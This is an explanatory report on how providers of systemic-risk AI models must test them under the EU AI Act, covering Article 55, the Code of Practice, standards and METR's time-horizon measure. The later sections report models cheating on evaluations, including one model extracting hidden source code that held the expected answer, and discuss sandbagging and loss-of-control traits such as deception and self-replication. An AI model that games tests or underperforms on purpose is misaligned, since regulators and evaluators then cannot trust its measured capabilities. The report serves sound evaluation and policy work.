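# Public evaluation protocols and tools for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

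## The evaluation duty and the terms needed to follow it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since then. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large, general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and that other firms build into their own products. Providers of the most capable models must test them for large-scale dangers using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not name any, so each provider has to find or build its own, and the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these providers, has to judge whether the choice was good enough.

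Much material is public, including tests that universities, government institutes and companies have released and free software for running them. Whether it is enough depends on what the law requires and of whom.

### Which models the duty covers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can integrate into many different systems. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites a rough guide from the Act's preamble, under which a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. A model that handles only images or only sound can also qualify if it is flexible enough. Article 2, whose current text is reproduced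 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union.

A billion parameters is a low threshold, and providers of most models above it have only light duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The duty to evaluate applies to a much smaller group, models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk tied to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

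The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this group. The model may have high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools.

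In practice, a model's classification depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.08 × 10^25, just over it. The Commission's questions and answers, citing a 2024 estimate, put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros.

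Training compute measures what went into a model and is only a proxy for what the model can do, but a provider can calculate it early. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know this before training ends because they have to reserve the computers. A provider can also contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must then demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no such risk. Capability tests are the natural evidence for this, so they can matter before it is settled whether the evaluation duty applies.

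The number of companies this threshold covers is uncertain. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on model safety wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, given estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do so by delegated act, but the text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

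Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is one with systemic risk. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers of a new model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on its guidelines.

### What Article 55 and Annex XI each require

Two passages of the EU AI Act mention evaluation protocols and tools, and they are easy to mistake for the same rule. *Article 55* lists the duties of providers of models with systemic risk, while *Annex XI* lists the contents of the technical documentation.

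| | Article 55(1)(a) | Annex XI, Section 2, point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | How the provider tests | What the provider documents |
| Wording on methods | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | "available public evaluation protocols and tools or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies" |
| Methods that are not public | No mention either way | Expressly allowed |
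| Adversarial testing | Part of the duty | Covered in point 2: a description of the measures, "where applicable" |

Article 55 sets the standard for testing and requires adversarial testing. This means deliberately trying to get dangerous help or bad behaviour out of a model, which practitioners often call red teaming. Article 55 does not use the word "public". Annex XI requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It mentions public protocols first, but the words "or otherwise" allow any other methods the provider used.

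Fully documenting a test under Annex XI does not show that the test meets Article 55. For example, a provider might test its model for biological risk with questions that its own staff wrote and that it keeps secret because the answers are dangerous. It could easily describe that test under Annex XI, but the description would not establish whether the test is "standardised" under Article 55. Another provider might run a well-known public benchmark from three years ago on which every recent model scores close to the maximum. Its documentation would also be in order, but it would struggle to argue that the test reflects the state of the art.

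"Public" in Annex XI describes the protocols and tools. It does not require anyone to publish the results. The provider records those in documentation it keeps for the authorities, and Article 55(3) requires that any information the authorities obtain, including trade secrets, be kept confidential. An outsider may therefore know which test a provider ran without knowing how the model performed.

Article 55 also lists evaluation separately from the wider duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A test result is evidence about a model. To assess risk from that evidence, someone must also consider who might use the model, for what purpose, and with what other resources.

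### Dates, and the amendments of July 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, which include requesting information and obtaining access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2027 as the compliance deadline for providers of models released before August 2025.

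The EU amended the Act a week before enforcement began. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the model rules in Articles 51 to 55, Annex XI and Annex XIII, or the starting date for the model duties.

The Omnibus makes one change to Chapter V, which concerns codes of practice. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, giving it general validity across the Union. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. According to the preamble, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Accounts of the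 Act from before July 2026 may describe the old approval step.

### The Code and its four specified risks

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary, or by other means. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, but the detail on testing is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign this chapter commit to identifying each model's systemic risks, analysing each risk and going ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

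Signatories identify risks in two ways. They work through a broad list of possible harms, from threats to critical infrastructure and public mental health to the concentration of power, and decide which of them could be systemic for the model in question. Four further risks are always on the list, whatever that exercise turns up:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or release a weapon.
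- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes in the Code include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

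Loss of control depends on both *capability*, what the model is able to do, and *propensity*, what it tends to do when more than one action is available. The other three risks mostly concern what a person could do with the model's help, so capability is the first thing to measure for them. An exam measures capability reasonably well, but it is a much weaker way to find out how a model will behave when it appears that nobody is checking.

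The definitions of the weapons and cyber-attack risks are also difficult to apply because both refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which requires comparing what people can do with and without the model. Testing the model alone covers only one side of that comparison. The Code's examples of evaluation methods therefore extend beyond question sets and benchmarks to human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model's help, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, so a signatory that ran only fixed benchmarks would not comply.

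### The vocabulary of testing, in one example

An invented cyber test shows how the main terms fit together. An engineer sets up two virtual computers on a network with no outside connection. The model gets a command line on the first, so it can type commands and read the output. The second runs a web application with a security flaw, and a file behind the application contains a random string of characters. The model solves the task if it retrieves the string.

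The *evaluation protocol* is the written procedure for the test. It fixes the task, the number of commands the model may issue, the number of attempts, the rule for success and how the tester reports the result. These settings can affect the result as much as the model does. If the model has a 20% chance of finding the string on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Both figures are correct for the same model on the same task, so a reader needs to know the number of attempts to interpret either one.

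The *evaluation tool* is the software that runs the protocol. It starts the two virtual computers, gives the model its instructions, checks the string and logs every command. If the engineer collects forty such tasks with a single scoring rule, to test many models, the set is a *benchmark*. A benchmark is not always a full protocol, because it may leave the command limit or the number of attempts to whoever runs it.

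A language model by itself only produces output such as text. A *scaffold* is the software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A simple scaffold does only this, while a richer one also lets the model keep notes, make a plan or start again when an approach fails. Tools and scaffolds are hard to separate in practice because evaluation software often includes a basic scaffold.

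*Elicitation* is the technical work of bringing out the full range of what a model can do. A model that fails the cyber task may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of commands, lost track of what it had already tried, or refused because its developer trained it to turn down requests for hacking. An evaluator can raise the limit, improve the instructions, add standard security software, or test a version of the model without the refusals. The Code requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and to match the tools and scaffolds that the model is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task in that setting, but a failure is informative only to the extent that the elicitation was good.

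The Code also defines three terms for the quality of a test. *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate within the test setting and free of faults in the method. The cyber test would lack it if a faulty script rejected correct strings, or if the model's training data had included the solution. *External validity* means that the result is a usable guide to behaviour elsewhere. A perfect score on two undefended virtual computers may not show how well the model would attack a company whose security staff are watching the network. *Reproducibility* means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Publishing the tasks and the software makes that easier, but developers may then collect the published solutions as training data for the next model, which can reduce internal validity.

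## What can count as a standardised, state-of-the-art protocol

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, a provider can show that it has met the evaluation duty by complying with a harmonised standard, following a code of practice, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. None of these routes currently provides a finished test protocol, so providers have to work out what would count as one from voluntary guidance, draft documents and the Code's general requirements.

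### The three routes and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard would give a provider the most protection. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, its legal gazette. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The provider has to show that it followed the standard, and anyone who thinks its testing was inadequate has to explain why following it was not enough. A standard on reporting benchmark scores, for example, would not help a provider show that its red teaming was adequate.

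The Code does not give the same presumption, although commentators sometimes write that it does. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it attaches the presumption to harmonised standards alone. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also states, in its first objective, that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory's cyber tests fell short of Article 55 even if the signatory had followed the Code. Signing is still useful because both sides know in advance what the AI Office will look for.

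Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Digital Omnibus has since removed the approval step. "Approved" is probably best read as meaning that the Commission has assessed the code as covering the duties, but the wording leaves some room for argument.

A provider that has not signed the Code and relies on "alternative adequate means" must argue from the Act itself that its protocols are standardised and reflect the state of the art, because Article 55 gives no criteria for adequacy. The Commission can now test such arguments. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. The AI Office would find it hard not to use the Code as a yardstick, even for companies that rejected it, because no other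 EU text describes adequate testing in similar detail.

According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" itself when standards fail to arrive, and these give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. It can do so only if it has requested a standard, the request has failed (for instance because no standards body accepted it or the work missed its deadline), and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period. The Commission therefore cannot adopt common specifications for the model duties until it has requested a standard for them.

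### What exists in late 2026

No harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to exist. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, for AI standards, but only for high-risk AI systems. It is unclear whether they have begun work on evaluating general-purpose models. Their existing AI work has drawn criticism for being closed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

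A standard is unlikely to arrive soon. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four years. A request made today would produce a standard in late 2032 at the current average, or in late 2030 under the proposal. The proposal would also let companies use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system. These two changes could matter more for AI testing than the shorter timetable, since most of the relevant documents come from outside that system.

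Some standards come from ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. Their 42119 series on testing AI is meant to include a part on red teaming. Standards of this type usually define terms and procedures and leave the choice of test questions to the user. An ISO/IEC standard has no special status under the Act unless a European body adopts it and its reference appears in the Official Journal. However, the preamble to the Code of Practice recognises that signatories "may be able to rely on" international standards where they cover the same subject matter as the Code.

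The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced more specific guidance in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft takes technical staff through choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and it includes a glossary. It does not prescribe which benchmarks to use. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and it asked readers which were already established and which were still emerging. This suggests that NIST itself was unsure how much agreement there was on them.

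Others have nevertheless drawn on the draft, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation. The document covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, and only for people using existing tests. It excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents, propensity tests and human uplift studies. It therefore gives no guidance on most of what the Code requires for loss of control, where a model's propensities matter as much as its capabilities.

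Some of these gaps may close. The network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an announcement from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a consultation on a draft about uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

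Guidance from the AI Office would carry more weight with EU regulators, because the Code requires signatories to interpret its safety chapter in line with any such guidance. DG CNECT, the Commission department that houses the AI Office, has published at least one detailed study of how to interpret part of the chapter. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. A similar study of the evaluation rules would be more useful to the people who choose and run the tests.

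| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it standardises | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard for Article 55 | None appears to exist | Would depend on the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity |
| Safety chapter of the Code | Final, July 2025 | Terms, types of method and quality requirements; no tasks | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
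| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In several parts | Mainly terms and procedure | None by itself |
| AI 800-2 (NIST) | Draft; consultation closed in March 2026 | Procedure and terms | None |
| Draft on uplift studies (NIST) | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Procedure | None |
| Best-practice document (NAAIMES) | Published July 2026 | Procedure and terms | None, although the EU is a member |
| Study of risk responsibility (DG CNECT) | Published October 2026 | Nothing about testing | Not binding |

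None of these documents prescribes a set of tasks. If "standardised" in Article 55 meant that every provider must test its models on the same questions, no provider could currently comply.

### What the Code requires in place of a named protocol

The main requirement is in Measure 3.2 of the Code of Practice, which obliges signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" in the modalities relevant to each risk, such as text, images or sound. These evaluations can examine the model's capabilities, propensities, effects or affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, for example through access to tools). The methods must suit both the model and the risk.

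The measure gives eight examples of methods:

- question-and-answer sets
- task-based evaluations
- benchmarks
- red teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies
- model organisms
- simulations
- proxy evaluations for classified materials, which use stand-in tasks where the real ones would reveal state secrets

The list gives examples, so a signatory does not have to use every method on it. Some of the methods can be standardised more fully than others. Laboratories that run the same question set with the same software can expect similar scores. But uplift studies with the same written design will still have different participants, and red teams may find different weaknesses because their members have different skills.

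Open-ended testing, by contrast, is compulsory under Measure 3.2. It is meant to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities, and emergent properties, meaning traits that nobody designed or predicted. A fixed list of tasks cannot do this well, because it covers only what someone has already thought to test. A standard could still specify how long the testers work, what access they have and what they record.

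Before designing its tests, a signatory must also gather information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and forecasts, and use it in the design. Suppose incident reports show that criminals use AI mainly to write convincing phishing emails in several languages. An English-only test of whether a model can find software flaws would then only partly address the cyber risk, even if every other developer used it.

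Under Measure 1.2, signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's life, at trigger points that they define and justify in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. These evaluations do not have to meet the full requirements for rigour in the Code's third appendix. For example, a provider might run an automated cyber benchmark each time training compute rises by a set amount, and test more deeply if the score jumps suddenly. Signatories must carry out the full assessment, with rigorous evaluations, at least before the model goes on the market, and again if they have grounds to think their justification for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined.

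Public benchmarks suit the lighter role well, since they take few resources to repeat and an early warning does not have to be precise. The Code also gives them a more consequential role in deciding whether a new model needs independent external evaluation for a particular risk. The model is exempt if the signatory can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for that risk. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase it.

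Here a low score favours the provider, and poor elicitation also produces low scores. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin for measurement error and benchmarks that are at least state of the art. If both models scored 98% on a benchmark, the AI Office would learn almost nothing about whether the newer one was more dangerous.

### How "standardised" conflicts with "state of the art"

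Writing a standard means agreeing on a method and keeping it stable long enough for people to use it. A standard takes six years to write on average, but the state of the art in AI testing changes within months. The Code of Practice reflects this pace by giving a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example of a reason to update a Model Report, and by generally requiring signatories to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

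The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Under a literal reading, a new test could be state of the art while only a few laboratories used it, and lose that status once all the providers accepted it. A provider would then struggle to find any method that was both standardised by general agreement and state of the art.

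This reading may be too literal. The definitions apply to the Code, and Article 55 requires only that protocols and tools "reflect" the state of the art. The Act's rules on high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which is much closer to what the Code calls best practice. Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", so one could argue that it sets a higher bar. The Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide this.

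There are at least three ways to read the phrase so that a provider could comply with both halves.

**On one reading, the procedure is standardised and the tasks can change.** A standard would specify how to choose tasks, how many times to run them, how to score them and what to report, and evaluators would replace the tasks as models improved. The guidance from NIST and the international network mostly takes this form. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft from August 2026 that also does, a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own tests. Procedures stay useful for longer than questions do, but two providers can follow the same procedure and learn very different things. One might test biological risk with textbook questions and the other with problems from failed laboratory experiments, and both could document their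 sample sizes and scoring perfectly.

Even the procedure needs some flexibility. NAAIMES recommends always scoring outputs the same way when comparing models, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so using the same prompt for both can understate the second model's abilities.

**Standardising the tasks** would make scores easier to compare and let a regulator easily see whether a provider had run the required test. But once the tasks are public, they can end up in training data, and models eventually reach the top of the scale. Keeping the tasks secret helps with the first problem. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, and it will initially focus on models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model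 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A similar programme for dangerous capabilities would need a steady supply of new tasks and a trusted body to hold them, and providers would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

**Wide use could count as standardisation.** If most developers report results on the same benchmark, it could be called standardised without waiting for a committee. This is the fastest option and the closest to current practice. It also has some support in the Code, which counts having developed a "widely used" evaluation method as one indication that someone is qualified to evaluate models. But developers may adopt a test because it is cheap, familiar or likely to make their models look good. This reading would give the supervised companies considerable influence over the standard used to judge them, and it fits poorly with a definition of state of the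 art that goes beyond what those companies already accept.

Standardising the procedure seems the most workable of these readings, because it gives "standardised" and "state-of-the-art" distinct meanings. The provider follows a stable method and has to justify its current choice of tasks as up to date. This reading also fits the Code, which requires signatories to be able to explain to the AI Office why they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. Some shared tasks would still be useful for comparison. However, neither the Act nor the Code specifies which reading is correct, so a provider that picks one risks the Commission preferring another.

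### The proposal for an EU task force

One response to this problem is a permanent body that keeps the standards up to date. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a body while the Code was being drafted. It argued that regulators would soon base serious decisions on evaluations, possibly including fines or removing a model from the market, although no standards existed to ensure the quality of those evaluations. It also argued that rigid standards could do harm in a young field. The body would consist of vetted independent researchers who would publish revised standards regularly, for instance every twelve months, or sooner if a qualified alert called for it.

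The standards would promote four qualities. Three of them, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, later appeared in the Code with very similar definitions. The paper may have influenced the Code, but the similarity does not prove it, because Paskov and colleagues themselves drew on earlier literature.

The fourth quality is *portability*, meaning that different organisations can run and assess the same evaluation on their own computers without much extra engineering. A reproducible evaluation may not be portable, since a provider might publish everything needed to repeat a test and still leave an outside team with weeks of work to make the code run on another system. Portability matters under the Act because at least three parties may run evaluations: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts working for the AI Office. Paskov and colleagues gave Inspect, the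 UK institute's evaluation software, as an early example of a tool that helps. The Code does not make portability a separate requirement, but it encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure and accepts the use of public tools as one way to show reproducibility.

The paper suggested placing the task force in either of two bodies that the Act had already provided for. The Scientific Panel of independent experts is meant to help develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks, but its members must be independent of AI providers. The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, can include people from industry and set up sub-groups. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, is a permanent member, which links the Forum to formal standard-setting. In either body, the task force would match each systemic risk with examples of experiments that could reveal it. It would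 also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations before and after a model's release. Providers would have to supply documentation and deep access to their models, including versions without safety measures.

Paskov and colleagues acknowledged that the task force might be unable to match industry salaries, or might move too slowly because of conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators from entering a field that was already short of them. An official standard might also give people false confidence that the risks were under control, and it would be difficult to measure whether the standard was working. They listed several alternatives, including shared testing infrastructure, mandatory information sharing, and regulating the harm that AI systems cause instead of how companies test them.

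Under Article 40, only harmonised standards whose references are published in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity, so a provider that followed the task force's standards would not automatically get one. The Commission could still use the task force's standards to judge whether a provider's methods were adequate. That might change what providers do, especially if the standards were specific and the AI Office referred to them in its requests for information.

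No body with this mandate appears to exist two years later, and the Code does not commit providers to supporting one. But both of the groups proposed to host it are now active. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. The chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel took part in that meeting. The Forum could now set up a sub-group on evaluation standards without a change to the Act, and the Panel already has a mandate to work on benchmarks.

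## Choosing public tests for each systemic risk

Until some body sets common tasks, each provider has to choose its own. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives signatories a starting point by requiring them to write "systemic risk scenarios", which describe how each risk might come about. A test is relevant if it measures something that a scenario depends on. For example, if criminals in a scenario use the model to break into hospital networks, a test of breaking into a simulated company network is directly relevant, while a test of general programming skill is only loosely relevant.

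### What high and low scores can show

A relevant test is of limited use if it is too easy. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of its tasks. It then no longer separates those models, because on a hundred tasks the difference between 97% and 98% is one task, which could easily be luck. It also does not show the upper limit of their abilities, because they might have solved much harder tasks. A high score is still evidence that a model has the skill being tested, but it does not show that the risk is low.

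A low score can help to rule out a danger if the elicitation was good and the tasks are no harder than the act in the scenario. A model that cannot break into an undefended network, even with good tools and many attempts, would probably fail against a defended one. Failure at a task harder than a real attack would prove little, because the attacker might not need that skill.

Evaluators therefore want tests that are easier than causing the real harm but still too hard for the model, and these become scarcer as models improve. Under the Code's preamble, signatories can use a method below the state of the art if it conclusively rules out the risk. However, few models above the 10^25 threshold are likely to fail an old benchmark badly enough to rule out the risk.

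### Loss of control: the time horizon

Evaluators cannot stage a real loss of control, so they test for the abilities and tendencies that would make one possible. To cause one, a model would probably have to work for long periods without help, and it might also have to improve AI systems or hide its actions from the people overseeing it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure of autonomous work, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

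1. *Time people on the tasks.* METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).
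2. *Run the model.* Staff choose a scaffold and fix technical problems on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time.
3. *Check for cheating.* Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and the reviewers correct the scores.
4. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
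5. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 has about an 89% chance of completing a 15-minute task, which is three halvings below the horizon. Its chance falls to 11% for a 16-hour task, which is three doublings above the horizon. The model has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 30 minutes, so its horizon is four times shorter when measured at 80% success instead of 50%. The shorter horizon matters more to someone relying on the model for routine work. If an attacker can try again after failing, a success rate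 of 50% or even less may be the relevant level.

When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

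In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR publishes its analysis code and data but keeps some tasks private, so outsiders can check the statistics more easily than they can repeat the test.

A regulator can put more trust in the trend in METR's time horizons than in the figure for the one model it is assessing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons of individual models by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, those horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation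 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that human time is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### How the time-horizon test ran out of hard tasks

Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it cannot in order to estimate the model's ability. By early 2026 it was running short of the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements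 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

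METR has since added longer tasks anyway, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The test can measure stronger models again, but its results are less closely tied to actual human performance because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

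Low scores used to be useful evidence that a model posed little risk. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Partly on that basis, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with respect to automated AI research and "rogue replication" (a model copying itself and operating outside human control). A provider whose model can do a week's work cannot make the same argument and would need other evidence, such as evidence about the model's propensities or how well the provider's staff can monitor it.

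Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating attempts. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's ability to do the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability. The cheating is also relevant evidence when assessing the risk of loss of control.

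Models perform worse outside these tidy, automatically scored tasks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher.

### Loss of control: AI research and deception

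A model that could do AI research by itself might help to build successors that people understand less well. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024 and later included in its time-horizon suite, tests this ability with seven open-ended machine-learning problems. It scores each solution on a scale set by the starting code and an expert's reference solution. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The problems are public, which is convenient for providers, but seven problems from 2024 give only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

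Newer tests require judgement as well as engineering. In one of METR's November tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, METR judged none of them good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Models still have room to improve on these tests. The tests also depend on human graders, and METR has only a few of them, so they are far from a standard protocol.

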